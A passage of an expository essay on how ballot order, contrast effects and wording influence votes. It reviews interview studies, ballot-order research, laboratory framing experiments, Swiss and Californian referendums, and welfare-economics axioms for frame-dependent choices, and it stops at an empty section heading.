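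Limited information can be enough for a planner to manipulate a vote safely. Suppose a poll of ten voters shows that all ten find *a* acceptable and nine find each of the other options acceptable. If the planner shows *a* first to everyone, *a* gets ten approvals and no other option can get more than nine. In some other order, all the options might have tied. Knowing how many voters rank each option first can also be enough.

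These results show only that safe manipulation is possible for some electorate and some planner, and the electorates in the proofs are close to unanimous. In the proof about first places, the planner learns that *a* is everybody's favourite and stops it from tying with options that everybody likes less, which few people would object to. The theorems do not show that a poll would allow safe manipulation in a close contest, where a planner would most want it.

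### Contrast effects in interviews

The model's main assumption is that a good option makes the next one look worse, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The evidence that Fioravanti and Terzopoulou regard as closest to their model comes from job and scholarship interviews. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024; journal version 2025) covers 29,466 interviews for a prestigious German study grant and 8,423 at a large consulting company. Evaluators saw 12 candidates over two days for the grant and usually three in a day at the company, in an order close to random. Each candidate also had two other assessments from different evaluators, which gave the researchers an independent measure of quality.

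The same candidate got worse ratings after a stronger one. If the previous candidate had received a yes vote, the next was about 15 per cent less likely to get one for the grant (a drop of roughly 6 points from an average of 37 per cent) and about 40 per cent less likely at the company (roughly 12 points from an average of 30 per cent). The effect extended to final decisions. If the previous candidate in one of a person's two interviews received an additional yes vote, that person's chance of admission or a job offer fell by about 20 per cent relative to the average.

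Neither the grant programme's workshops nor the company's interview days had a fixed quota, so the evaluators were not rationing a limited number of yes votes. Radbruch and Schiprowski also considered the gambler's fallacy, in which evaluators who have just seen a good candidate think another is unlikely to come next, but simple versions of it did not fit the data. The previous candidate's influence was stronger when the two candidates were alike, for instance in gender or subject of study, and weaker after a longer break, as one would expect if evaluators compare each person with whoever comes most easily to mind.

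The interviews are strong evidence that order affects the judgments of trained people with a lot at stake. They support the anchoring model's general idea better than its exact rule. In the model, the best option so far sets the standard, however long ago the voter saw it, but in the interviews the previous candidate mattered about three times as much as the average other candidate. Later candidates also had some influence, which suggests that evaluators went back and adjusted their ratings, something the model's voters cannot do. A yes vote also made another yes less likely but far from impossible, even for a weaker candidate.

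### First place on the ballot

There is more evidence from elections, where candidates tend to gain from being listed first, though the size of the gain varies a great deal with the contest. California has randomised the order of candidates for statewide office since 1975, and Ho and Imai (2008) used this to measure the effect from 1978 to 2002 in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. In general elections, they detected an effect only on minor-party candidates, not on major-party ones. In primaries, where voters cannot go by party, every kind of candidate gained, and those from the major parties generally gained one to three percentage points.

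Summaries of this research often include a much larger figure, which is a poor guide to the usual effect of ballot order in a presidential race. Center for Civic Design (2025), in its guidance on randomising ballots, cites a 10-point advantage for George W. Bush in 2000 from being listed first instead of last. According to the MIT Election Lab's *Ballot Order Effects*, that estimate is for California, and the same researchers estimated an effect of just under two points in other states. California's 2000 election also falls within the period that Ho and Imai studied, and they describe their results as contradicting earlier findings of large effects for major parties.

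Ballot order can decide some less prominent contests. In a 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, where the order rotated between precincts, candidates did better when listed first than in any other position in almost 90 per cent of contests. In almost 10 per cent, the advantage exceeded the winner's margin. Meredith and Salant found that first-listed candidates in California's local elections were four to five percentage points more likely to win office than they would have been without an order effect. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) extended this to more than 29,000 local elections between 1995 and 2021. All candidates gained votes from being listed first, but non-white candidates gained significantly more than white ones.

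Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite this kind of research as motivation, but their model does not explain most of it. The model assumes that voters have fixed rankings, so a voter who may name only one candidate would name her favourite regardless of order. The first-place advantage probably comes largely from voters who have no clear ranking and settle for an early name, which would explain why it is larger where voters know less. Direct evidence for the model would have to come from approval ballots. Some participatory budgeting websites randomise the order of projects, so researchers could use their records to check whether people approve a project less often after seeing one they like more.

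### Randomising the order

Listing the options in random order is the obvious remedy, but many places do not use it. Laura Miller's *Election by Lottery* (2010) describes American states that list the incumbent or the incumbent's party first, or leave the ballot design to a local official. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou accept that randomising could reduce the influence of anchoring on average, but object that in elections it may raise concerns about transparency, uniformity and legitimacy. They also object that a group may want a procedure that is robust every time, not just on average.

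The strength of the second objection depends on how orders are assigned to voters. California's local elections use a single random order for all ballots. In the five-voter example, a single coin toss for everyone would be fair to the two projects, but *a* would win half the time even though most voters prefer *b*. The same would be true of a larger electorate with the same proportions.

If each voter gets an independent random order, chance matters much less. The two voters who prefer *a* always approve it, and each has a 50 per cent chance of seeing *b* first and approving it too. The other three do the reverse. On average, *a* gets 3.5 approvals and *b* gets 4. With only five voters, *b* still wins outright only 50 per cent of the time, *a* wins 19 per cent of the time and the rest are ties. But in a large electorate with the same proportions, about 70 per cent approve *a* and 80 per cent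 approve *b*, so *b* is almost certain to win. The objection is therefore serious for a committee but much less so for a city. Rotating names between districts, as California does for statewide races, falls in between.

Individual random orders also change what approval voting measures. A voter approves an acceptable second choice only if she sees it before her first choice, which has probability one half, and an acceptable third choice only if she sees it before both of the others, which has probability one third. In a large electorate where everyone finds every option acceptable, approval voting then works like a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a first place, ½ for a second, ⅓ for a third and so on. With three options, this is equivalent to scores of 1, ¼ and 0, halfway between plurality voting and the Borda count. Without the bias, all the options would have tied. Giving each voter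 a random order removes the planner's influence and most of the luck, but the outcome still reflects the anchoring.

*Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, which covers American elections in 2022, found that voters who ranked the candidates seemed less influenced by particular positions on the ballot. But some of them filled in the grid in geometric patterns, so the ballot's design could influence votes even when the order of the names was fully random.

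Warning people may not help. The German study grant programme tried informing its evaluators about the contrast effect, but this was ineffective. Radbruch and Schiprowski simulated alternatives, such as using an algorithm to reorder the candidates, adding independent assessments, and flagging doubtful cases for the final committee. These could reduce the contrast effect but would not easily eliminate it. Additional assessments are the closest to giving each voter a separate order, since a candidate who follows an outstanding one in one interview is unlikely to follow the same person in the next.

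## When a vote depends on how the election is presented

Reordering a ballot changes which option voters compare the next one against. Voters can also respond to how an election is described, even if the options, their order and their consequences stay the same. Experimenters have tested this in small groups voting with money at stake. In real referendums, researchers have relied on accidents, such as two nearly identical proposals on one ballot or a county that printed the wrong text.

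### Cooperators and competitors

*The framing of elections* (Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra, 2025) reports an experiment in which 144 people at a university laboratory in Spain voted in groups of six. Each group voted on options A, B, C and D, and the winning option determined how much each member earned. The groups were treated identically except that the instructions and every voting screen called the voters "cooperators" in half of the groups and "competitors" in the other half.

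The experiment used two payoff tables, which the economists called societies. In each, the six voters came in three types, with two voters of each type. These were the basic payoffs in the first society, in laboratory units worth 20 cents each:

| Voter type | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 20 | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| 3 | 55 | 30 | 60 | 80 |

C, the egalitarian option, gives everyone €12. D gives the group the largest total but divides it unequally. Each Type 3 voter gets €4 more than under C, and each of the other four voters gets €1 less. In the second society, C pays everyone 55 units, while D pays Type 1, 2 and 3 voters 60, 50 and 80 units respectively. Type 1 voters, like Type 3 voters, therefore do better under D than under C, although they would do best under A.

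Each person voted 12 times, taking the role of each type in each society once under plurality voting and once under approval voting. Nobody learned any results until the end, when the computer picked one of the 12 elections at random to determine the group's payments. The average payment was €12.

Each combination of society, rule and label produced 36 elections. The paper gives percentages for C under plurality voting, and its regression estimates imply the remaining counts:

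| Society | Rule | Label | C came first | D came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plurality | Cooperators | 29 | 18 |
| 1 | Plurality | Competitors | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | Approval | Cooperators | 35 | 4 |
| 1 | Approval | Competitors | 35 | 5 |
| 2 | Plurality | Cooperators | 7 | 24 |
| 2 | Plurality | Competitors | 2 | 29 |
| 2 | Approval | Cooperators | 5 | 29 |
| 2 | Approval | Competitors | 5 | 27 |

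(Some rows add up to more than 36, so the counts must include ties, which the computer broke at random.) Under plurality voting, the word "competitors" made C significantly less likely to come first in both societies, but it made no difference under approval voting.

### Who switched

Most of the change came from Type 3 voters. The economists excluded four people from this analysis for misunderstanding the instructions or using a phone, which left 70 under each label. In the first society, 24 of the 70 cooperators voted for C when they were Type 3, compared with 15 of the 70 competitors, while 46 cooperators and 53 competitors voted for D. In the second society, eight cooperators and four competitors voted for C when they were Type 3.

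Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain this by arguing that the competitive label pushes people towards their own best option, but only if they can justify it to themselves. D is the best option for Type 3 and also maximises the group's total earnings, so a Type 3 voter can abandon the equal split and still claim to serve the common good. Types 1 and 2 can't justify voting for A or B in this way. The second society allows a further check, because Type 1 voters there earn more from D than from C but most from A. Their support for C was 7 per cent under both labels.

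This explanation is plausible, but the data only weakly support the "only if" part. The shift among Type 3 voters barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated shifts for the other two types are also away from C, about two-fifths and a quarter as large, with margins of error of similar size. The experiment therefore cannot show that Type 3 voters responded more strongly than the others. The paper also doesn't report what voters expected of one another. Someone who expects "competitors" to vote selfishly may vote for D because they think C cannot win, without having become any more selfish.

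### Why the voting rule mattered

A Type 3 voter has to abandon C to support D under plurality voting, but she can support both under approval voting, and most did. In the first society, 80 per cent of cooperators approved C when they were Type 3, and 86 per cent approved D. Approval voting also removes the worry about wasting a vote, since voters can approve both their favourite and a more likely winner.

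The ballots do not show that approval voting made people less sensitive to the label. The competitive label reduced plurality votes for C by 5 percentage points in the first society and 2 in the second. It reduced approvals of C by 3 points in the first society and 8 in the second. None of the changes in approvals was statistically significant, but they were no smaller on average than the changes in plurality votes.

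The main difference was how close the elections were. Among cooperators in the first society, C had 37 per cent of the plurality votes and D had 25. Among competitors, C had 32 per cent and D had 30, and when an election is that close, a small shift in votes can change many results, as it did for panels choosing between procedures. Under approval voting, 79 per cent of cooperators' ballots included C and 46 per cent included D, so a loss of three points could not threaten C's lead. In the second society, C trailed D by so many approvals that losing a few more hardly mattered.

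The evidence that the label mattered more under one rule than the other is also mixed. An effect can be significant under plurality and absent under approval without differing significantly between the two. In the paper's regressions, the difference between the rules is significant in the second society, where C seldom came first under either rule, but not in the first society.

### Gains and losses

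An earlier experiment by the same team gives more reason to doubt that approval voting protects against framing in general. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra (2021), in *The Role of Payoff Valence on Voting*, used the same two societies, the same two rules and the same arrangement of 12 elections per person, with 141 people after three exclusions. Half of the groups saw what each option would earn them, and the other half saw what it would subtract from a starting sum of 100 units, so that "60" became "−40". Each option led to the same final earnings in both versions, so only the description differed, as in the disease problem.

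The team had two opposite predictions. If people are reluctant to harm others, they should avoid selfish options more when those options appear as other people's losses. If people care mostly about their own losses, they should vote more selfishly when outcomes are presented as losses. The results fit the second prediction better. In the first society, 63 per cent of plurality votes went to the voter's own best option when outcomes were presented as gains, and 77 per cent when they were presented as losses.

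The results of the elections in the first society changed under both rules:

| Winner in the first society | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| C, plurality voting | 43% | 21% |
| D, plurality voting | 22% | 36% |
| C, approval voting | 91% | 52% |
| D, approval voting | 1% | 35% |

Describing payoffs as losses reduced C's share of victories by 22 points under plurality voting and by 39 points under approval voting. In their 2025 paper, the team cite this experiment as evidence that framing affects approval voting less. The figures do not bear that out. Support for selfish options rose by 14 points under plurality voting and 17 under approval voting in the first society, and by 6 and 17 points in the second. Only the 6-point rise was not significant. (The two papers appear to count ties differently, so their percentages for the same option are not comparable.)

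The number of options that people approved may explain why the two frames had such different effects. C is nobody's favourite, so under approval voting it depends on people who approve a second option. With gains, voters in the first society approved an average of 1.97 options when D would leave them worse off than C, and 1.86 when it would leave them better off. With losses, those averages fell to 1.62 and 1.46. The word "competitors" had almost no effect on the number of approvals in the first society, which stayed at about two per ballot. Approval voting seems to protect a compromise as long as people are willing to approve more than their favourite, so a frame that makes them stricter would remove that protection.

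In the second society, people again cast more selfish approval ballots when outcomes were described as losses, but the winners were nearly the same under both descriptions. The only significant difference in results was in the opposite direction, with C winning 3 per cent of plurality elections under gains and 13 per cent under losses. A large shift in ballots can thus leave the winner unchanged if one option is far enough ahead, and chance can decide a few elections among six people.

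### Two titles on one Swiss ballot

On 26 November 2000, Swiss voters decided on two popular initiatives that both proposed an earlier and more flexible retirement age. (An initiative is a constitutional amendment that reaches the ballot if 100,000 voters sign it.) The Swiss Association of Commercial Employees, which represents clerks, proposed one of them and called in its title for a more flexible state pension and no rise in women's retirement age. The Green Party proposed the other and called in its title for flexible retirement from the age of 62 for both sexes.

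Bütler and Maréchal (2007), in *Framing Effects in Political Decision Making*, treated this as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that resembles an experiment. The clerks' initiative received 39.5 per cent of the vote and the Greens' 46.0 per cent. Both failed because an initiative needs a majority of both voters and cantons, the Swiss states. The canton of Valais accepted the Greens' proposal but not the clerks'.

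Comparisons between elections usually have to account for differences in who votes, but here the same people voted on both proposals. Turnout was 41.66 per cent for one and 41.71 per cent for the other. The votes took place on the same day, so opinions had no time to change. The parties, the government and the interest groups made the same recommendation on both proposals, and the media covered them equally. The government's information booklet, which normally gives each initiative its own section, discussed the two together.

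Bütler and Maréchal tested two other explanations for the gap. The first is that voters may have made mistakes. Random mistakes should cancel out where many people vote, so the gap should shrink towards zero in larger municipalities. Across 2,884 municipalities, the gap varied widely in the smallest places but settled at about six points in the large ones.

Voters may also have used their ballots to send a message about the sponsors, which has no downside if their vote cannot affect the result. Such protest votes should be rarer where the vote looks close. To judge where voters could expect a close result, Bütler and Maréchal used a similar initiative from 1998, whose results by canton correlated at over 0.98 with those of both later initiatives. The gap was no smaller in cantons where the 1998 vote had been close. But the survey evidence suggested some protest voting. Supporters of the right-wing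 Swiss People's Party, for instance, were more likely than others to back only the clerks' proposal.

The survey also offers some evidence that the titles were responsible. Interviewers telephoned 1,024 citizens within two weeks of the vote and asked what each initiative was about. Women's retirement age came up in 86 answers about the clerks' initiative and 19 about the Greens'. People who connected the clerks' initiative with women's retirement and the Greens' with a lower or flexible retirement age were about 25 percentage points more likely to vote differently on the two. People who decided more than four weeks before the vote were less likely to split their votes. By stressing women's retirement, the clerks apparently lost voters who wanted earlier retirement for everybody.

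This part of the evidence is weaker than the official count. Only about 49 of the 478 voters with usable answers had split their votes, 29 supporting only the Greens' proposal and 20 only the clerks'. The difference of nine people is about two percentage points, less than a third of the gap in the official count. People who split their votes may also have remembered the initiatives as more different than they had seemed at the time.

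The proposals also differed in content. The clerks' text set the age at 63 and the Greens' at 62, and the Greens' text did not require people to stop working to claim a pension. Bütler and Maréchal reply that parliament would have written virtually the same law after either victory, and that both committees acknowledged this. A voter could still have consistently preferred 62 to 63, or taken the title as a fair guide to what the sponsors wanted. The Swiss vote is strong evidence that titles matter on a familiar subject. It is weaker evidence of a framing effect in the strict sense, which requires two equivalent descriptions. The titles instead drew attention to different parts of the proposals, which political scientists call emphasis framing.

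### The wrong words in Fresno County

California's Proposition 23, in November 2010, would have suspended the state's law on greenhouse gas emissions until unemployment fell. The original ballot description referred to "major polluters", and a Sacramento judge ordered the state to change this to "major sources of emissions". According to Election Updates' *Fresno County ballot language error* (2010), the 380,000 voters of Fresno County were still going to receive the old wording. The county also kept the old wording for Proposition 22, which concerned the division of tax revenue between the state and local governments.

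Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, compared Fresno with the rest of the state, where voters read the corrected text. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, which attracted relatively little attention, but had no statistically significant effect on the vote on Proposition 23, which had a vigorous campaign. The researchers also used the same wordings in a survey in an area where neither proposition was prominent, to see how people responded without the campaign. They concluded that a measure's framing affects its success if relatively few people are paying attention to it.

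The California comparison is cleaner than the Swiss one in one way, because each pair of ballots described the same legal text. But it is weaker in that Fresno's voters are not the same people as other Californians, so researchers have to estimate how Fresno would have voted with the correct wording. In the Swiss case, the same voters judged both proposals. The two California propositions also differed in more than the attention they received. "Polluters" may be too mild a change from "sources of emissions" to move people who already have a view on climate policy, whatever the campaign. An effect that is not statistically significant may also be real but small.

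### What campaigns change

A better test of a campaign's influence keeps the issue and the frames the same and changes only the time. In *Campaigns do matter*, Beach, Fenger and Senninger (2025) did this before Denmark's June 2022 referendum on ending the country's opt-out from European Union defence cooperation. They ran a survey experiment with 3,295 people five to six weeks before the vote and repeated it with 3,254 others in the last week. Each person read either no argument or one of four short arguments about the benefits or dangers of voting yes or no. These arguments added content rather than just rewording the choice.

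In the early survey, an argument about the dangers of voting no raised support for ending the opt-out by 5.7 points compared with the group that read no argument. An argument about the dangers of voting yes lowered support by 4.7 points, though the margin of error for that estimate just included zero. Arguments about benefits had little effect. In the last week, none of the four arguments had a detectable effect on voters as a whole. In a separate panel of voters, the share who felt they knew enough to decide had risen from 45 to 67 per cent.

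The decline is in the direction that Binder and colleagues' account predicts, but the difference between the two surveys was significant only for the argument about the dangers of voting yes. Opponents of the change had used that argument to warn of an EU army, and experts had widely discredited the warning by the end of the campaign. Reading the argument in the last week increased support for a yes vote among more educated voters. Beach and colleagues suggest these voters decided that a side with no better argument did not deserve their vote.

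Campaigns do not always make voters immune to frames. *Reality Bites* (2015) describes a survey experiment around a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, in which frames mainly reinforced the positions people already had through their parties. In 2000, the titles of the two Swiss initiatives had an effect even though the public had already voted on several pension reforms. The campaign could inform people about whether earlier retirement was a good idea, but everyone treated the initiatives as equivalent, so it gave voters little reason to think about how they differed. Voters who wanted to distinguish between them could use the titles. On this reading, which none of the studies tested, a campaign weakens a frame only when it supplies information on the point the frame emphasises.

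A campaign that makes voters less sensitive to a ballot title can still influence them, and can change more votes than the title would have. Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups*, studied a political committee's mailings in Oregon in 2008, in an experiment that involved about 18 per cent of the state's households. The mailings influenced how people voted but not whether they turned out, and the results suggest that two initiatives would have passed without the campaign against them.

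### Laboratory and field

| Change in presentation | Shift | Competing information | Did a real or laboratory result change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Competitors" for "cooperators", Spain | Plurality votes for C down 5 and 2 points | None | Yes, in laboratory elections |
| Losses for gains, Spain | Selfish plurality votes up 14 and 6 points | None | Yes, in one society |
| Title of pension initiative, Switzerland | 6.5 points | National campaign that treated both alike | No, both initiatives failed |
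| Old for corrected wording, Fresno County | Detectable on Proposition 22 only | Little on 22, a great deal on 23 | No for Proposition 23 |
| Arguments about dangers, Denmark | About 5 points early, none detectable late | Little early, a great deal late | Not tested, survey only |

Laboratory effects are not consistently larger than field effects. The word "competitors" moved fewer votes than the Swiss titles did. Survey experiments without a campaign can produce bigger shifts, but they often use stronger wording. The Journalist's Resource reports one by Hastings and Cann in which about 39 per cent of people supported a measure when its title referred to eliminating rights, and slightly more than half did when the title referred to protecting marriage. The titles mattered most to people unsure about the issue. These comparisons mix differences in wording, subject and attention, so they can't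 reliably show how much to reduce a laboratory effect to estimate the effect in a real vote.

It is also unclear which of the two settings had higher stakes. A laboratory voter could gain or lose a few euros, but with six voters her ballot had a good chance of deciding the election. A Swiss voter had years of pension at stake and practically no chance of being decisive. Anyone who thinks framing effects disappear when a vote matters would have to specify whether they mean the size of the payoff or the chance of deciding the result. The laboratory voters had clear incentives and complete information about everyone's payoffs, and their ballots still changed with the description.

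The winner changed more easily in the laboratory elections because of their design. Each had six voters in three equal camps, and the economists chose payoffs that set a fair option against an efficient one. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the results depend on the particular societies. In a referendum, a better title can change the result only if the vote is close. If the title is worth 6.5 points, it can get an initiative past 50 per cent that would otherwise have received between 43.5 and 50 per cent. The clerks' initiative, at 39.5 per cent, was below that range, so the Greens' title did not change the law. It would have won the popular vote for a proposal about four points more popular, but that proposal would also have needed a majority of the cantons.

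## What to aggregate when evaluations depend on the frame

The organiser of a vote has to choose a wording for the ballot, even if they know that another wording would reverse some people's votes. They therefore need a reason to count the votes cast under one wording instead of the votes people would have cast under the other. Arrow's model gives no such reason, because it starts with a single ranking for each person.

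An invented panel makes the problem concrete. Seven evaluators, with the same opinions as in Bonnefon's table, have judged an employee whom the firm will promote only if he is both competent and motivated. They must now choose between the premise-based procedure, which would promote him, and the conclusion-based procedure, which would not. Before they choose, their secretary sends round one of two summaries:

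- *Positive:* four of you find him competent, four find him motivated, and two find him both.
- *Negative:* three of you find him incompetent, three find him unmotivated, and five find him at least one of the two.

If "incompetent" just means "not competent", the summaries are equivalent. Suppose that the members respond as follows:

| Members | Choice after the positive summary | Choice after the negative summary |
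|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Premise-based | Premise-based |
| 4 and 5 | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
| 6 and 7 | Conclusion-based | Conclusion-based |
| **Result** | **Premise-based, 5–2** | **Conclusion-based, 4–3** |

Bonnefon's participants showed no clear effect of this kind when only the wording changed. But on a panel this evenly divided, two people who respond to the wording are enough to decide whether the employee gets his promotion.

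### Frame-dependence as an error

Members 4 and 5 read the same facts about the same man both times, so it is natural to call one of each member's answers a mistake. If so, the panel should count what they would have chosen if the wording had not misled them.

Gold and List explain how someone could make such a mistake without ever believing a plain contradiction. In their model, a person considers propositions one at a time and has an initial disposition on each, the judgment she would make on it in isolation. When she reaches a proposition, she checks whether the ones she has already accepted settle it. If they do, she accepts what follows from them, even against her disposition. Otherwise she follows her disposition.

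Suppose that member 4 would accept each of these statements on its own:

- *P:* the panel should follow the majority on each quality.
- *If P, then Q:* if the panel should follow the majority on each quality, it should declare him competent and motivated.
- *Not Q:* the panel should not declare him competent and motivated, since five of its seven members disagree.

Any two of these are consistent, but all three cannot be true together. The order in which she considers them decides which one she gives up:

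| Step | Qualities first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts *P* | Accepts *not Q* |
| 2 | Accepts *if P, then Q* | Accepts *if P, then Q* |
| 3 | Has to accept *Q*, against her disposition | Has to reject *P*, against her disposition |

She ends up supporting the premise-based procedure and the promotion if she starts with the qualities, but opposing both if she starts with the verdict.

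Gold and List call dispositions like hers implicitly inconsistent. One consistent set of statements that she accepts entails *Q* and another entails *not Q*, although she is not disposed to accept both a statement and its negation. Considering propositions in different orders can lead a person to opposite decisions on one of them if and only if her dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about it. If two such sets exist, she can start with either and reach the conclusion it entails. Opposite decisions require two such sets because she accepts a proposition only if she is disposed to accept it or it follows from others that she is disposed to accept. To notice the inconsistency herself, she would have to work out everything that her opinions jointly imply, which few people do.

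A framing effect also requires that the two presentations lead a person through the propositions in different orders, which is a question for psychologists. Gold and List suggest that this happens in the disease problem. People may accept both that it is wrong to risk saving nobody when another programme is sure to save some, and that it is wrong to condemn some people to certain death when another programme might spare everyone. The word "saved", they suggest, makes people think of the first principle, and they choose the safe programme before the second occurs to them. The word "die" makes them think of the second principle first, so they choose the risky programme.

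The best evidence that frame-dependence is an error is that people often want to correct their inconsistencies when they see them. *The view from Manywhere* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) describes an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which participants chose both between options and between principles of consistent choice. Participants endorsed the standard principles about 85 per cent of the time. When their choices broke a principle they had endorsed, nearly 79 per cent of the revisions they made brought the choices into line with it.

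However, people who want to be consistent may not have a consistent preference to return to. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people would like their preferences not to depend on the frame but are often unsure how to resolve a conflict. Thinking for longer may not help. In Gold and List's model, a person in the disease problem who goes on to consider both principles keeps the one she reached first and rejects the other.

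Asking the question differently may not reveal a true preference either. Gold and List describe an experiment on two candidates for an engineering job, whom employers had rated on technical knowledge and human relations. When participants chose directly, 65 per cent picked the candidate with more technical knowledge. In another task, they filled in a missing score to make the two candidates equally suitable, and their answers implied that only 34 per cent preferred the more technical candidate. If participants do have a true preference, these answers don't show which task measures it.

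Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object more generally that economists who correct people's choices assume a rational agent inside each person and offer no psychology to explain its rationality. These economists picture the agent surrounded by a psychological shell that prevents it from getting what it wants. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends against this objection theories that define a person's welfare by their informed preferences. But even if such theories are right about welfare, they help the panel only if information would settle the matter, and members 4 and 5 already know how everyone voted.

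### Frames that carry information

Responding to a frame can also be reasonable, because a listener can learn something from which of two logically equivalent descriptions a speaker chooses. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) recounts an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to call a cup filled to the halfway mark "half empty" if it had started out full. Listeners who heard "half empty" were in turn more likely to infer that the cup had started out full.

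The researchers then tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team and described a player who either "made 40%" of his shots or "missed 60%". Some students rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.93 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed".

Other students read one of the two descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed that he makes 42 per cent of his shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49 per cent. Each estimate was then given to another student as background information, along with a description of the player that included both figures. These students rated him at 5.50 on average if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". They had all read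 the same description, so the difference must have come from the estimates. The difference of 1.04 points was not significantly different from the ordinary framing effect of 1.51. The evidence that wording changed the estimates is weaker, because the difference between 42 and 49 per cent only just reached statistical significance.

If inferences cause the effect, people who already know what is typical should be less affected. Leong and colleagues recruited 364 people online, including many basketball fans, and gave them a six-question quiz on professional basketball. The player they rated now either made 60 per cent of his free throws or missed 40 per cent, which a fan would recognise as poor. The estimated effect of the wording was 2.27 points among people who got every question wrong and 0.56 among those who got every question right. The same people also rated a medical treatment described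 by either its 85 per cent survival rate or its 15 per cent death rate. The wording changed those ratings by about 2.4 points, regardless of quiz score.

Knowledge of basketball therefore seems to have protected people only when the question was about basketball. This fits the finding that philosophical training did not protect people from the disease problem, since people don't learn from it what is normal in an epidemic. But Leong and colleagues measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so fans may differ from other people in other ways. In an unplanned analysis, only women showed the predicted pattern. Men showed no framing effect in the basketball story, whatever their knowledge score.

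The value of the panel secretary's wording depends on how the secretary chose it. A secretary who has seen many panels may write "three find him incompetent" because three is unusually many. Members 4 and 5 could then reasonably become more worried about promoting the wrong person and choose the procedure that avoids it. The ballots they cast after reading this negative summary would deserve to count, because they rest on more information. If the secretary chose the wording by tossing a coin, the same inference would be reasonable but mistaken. If the secretary wanted to stop the promotion, counting those ballots would reward manipulation.

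Even an honest signal causes trouble when a group votes, because every member reads the same summary and a majority vote can count the secretary's opinion several times. The secretary would do better to state the information outright, for instance by reporting how many votes employees usually get. Members could then decide how much weight to give it, and they would learn less from the choice between "competent" and "incompetent".

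### No privileged frame

A ballot needs some wording, so nobody can observe how a person would vote without any. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev make the same point about a restaurant where customers are more likely to choose a cake if it is at the front of the buffet. The cake has to be somewhere, though an economist may call its position irrelevant, and customers' choices when it is at the back are no more natural than when it is at the front.

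Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, define a context as a feature of the situation that influences a person's choice but that the economist regards as irrelevant to the person's welfare. They identify four axioms about how choices relate to welfare. In the notation below, *C*(γ) is the person's choices in context γ, and *W*(γ) ranks the options by how good they are for the person in that context.

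- *Normative individualism:* an option can be better for someone than another only if they would choose it over the other in at least one context, and it is better if they would do so in every context.
- *Choice context-independence:* people make the same choices in every context, so *C*(γ) = *C*(γ′) for any two contexts.
- *Normative context-independence:* what is better for someone is the same in every context, so *W*(γ) = *W*(γ′).
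- *Consumer sovereignty:* in each context, what someone chooses is what is better for them, so *W*(γ) = *C*(γ).

Choice context-independence describes behaviour, and the other three are value judgments. If people's choices never vary, normative individualism implies the other two value judgments. Someone who chooses *x* over *y* once will always do so, which makes *x* better in every context, as the choices indicate. Traditional welfare economists assume that choices are stable, so they never have to decide which value judgment matters most.

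Member 4's choices make that decision unavoidable. (She votes on what the firm should do, not on what is good for her, but the structure is the same if *W* stands for what she really favours.) Consumer sovereignty implies that she really favours the premise-based procedure after the positive summary and the conclusion-based one after the negative summary. Normative context-independence requires her to really favour the same procedure both times. Normative individualism does not settle which one, because she chooses each procedure in one of the contexts.

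Lecouteux and Mitrouchev classify approaches by the axiom they give up. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want to steer people towards the choices they would make without biases, keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty. Robert Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty and gives up normative context-independence, because he thinks people should be free to satisfy whatever preferences they have at the time. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set aside the choices that vary with the context and keep all four axioms for the rest.

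A good argument supports giving every context equal standing. According to an article on the LSE blog site, people's basic desires, such as those for health and tasty food, are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. If so, someone who trades them off differently on different days has made no mistake. In *On choice inconsistency* (2024), Oliver likewise objects to treating inconsistency as an error. He criticises behavioural economists for still assuming that people ought to maximise utility after finding that their choices are systematically inconsistent. Member 4 may similarly care about both the panel's reasons and its members' overall verdicts, without a fixed view on which matters more.

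However, accepting each choice as it comes would let the secretary decide the promotion. For a similar reason, *The view from Manywhere* stops short of Sugden's position. Its criterion is that a situation is better if fewer influences on a person's choice escape their notice. Member 4 should therefore know that the summary has two versions and imagine reading each. If she still wants different procedures after different summaries, the economist has no grounds for overruling her. In a later paper, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) defend normative individualism as arguably the most desirable of these values and propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty.

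Treating all frames equally also means that combining one person's preferences raises the same problems as combining those of a group. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest thinking of a person as a group of selves, one for each context, and show how Arrow's conditions would apply to them. If a voter ranks three candidates ABC under one wording, BCA under another and CAB under a third, a majority vote among her selves would produce a Condorcet cycle instead of a ranking.

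Even two options can cause difficulty if there are three wordings. Suppose that voters 1 and 2 each choose X under two wordings and Y under the other, while voter 3 always chooses Y. If each voter's most frequent choice counts as their vote, X wins by two to one. If the organiser adds up all nine ballots, Y wins by five to four. As in the doctrinal paradox, the order of the steps in the count determines the result.

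### Remedies for the panel

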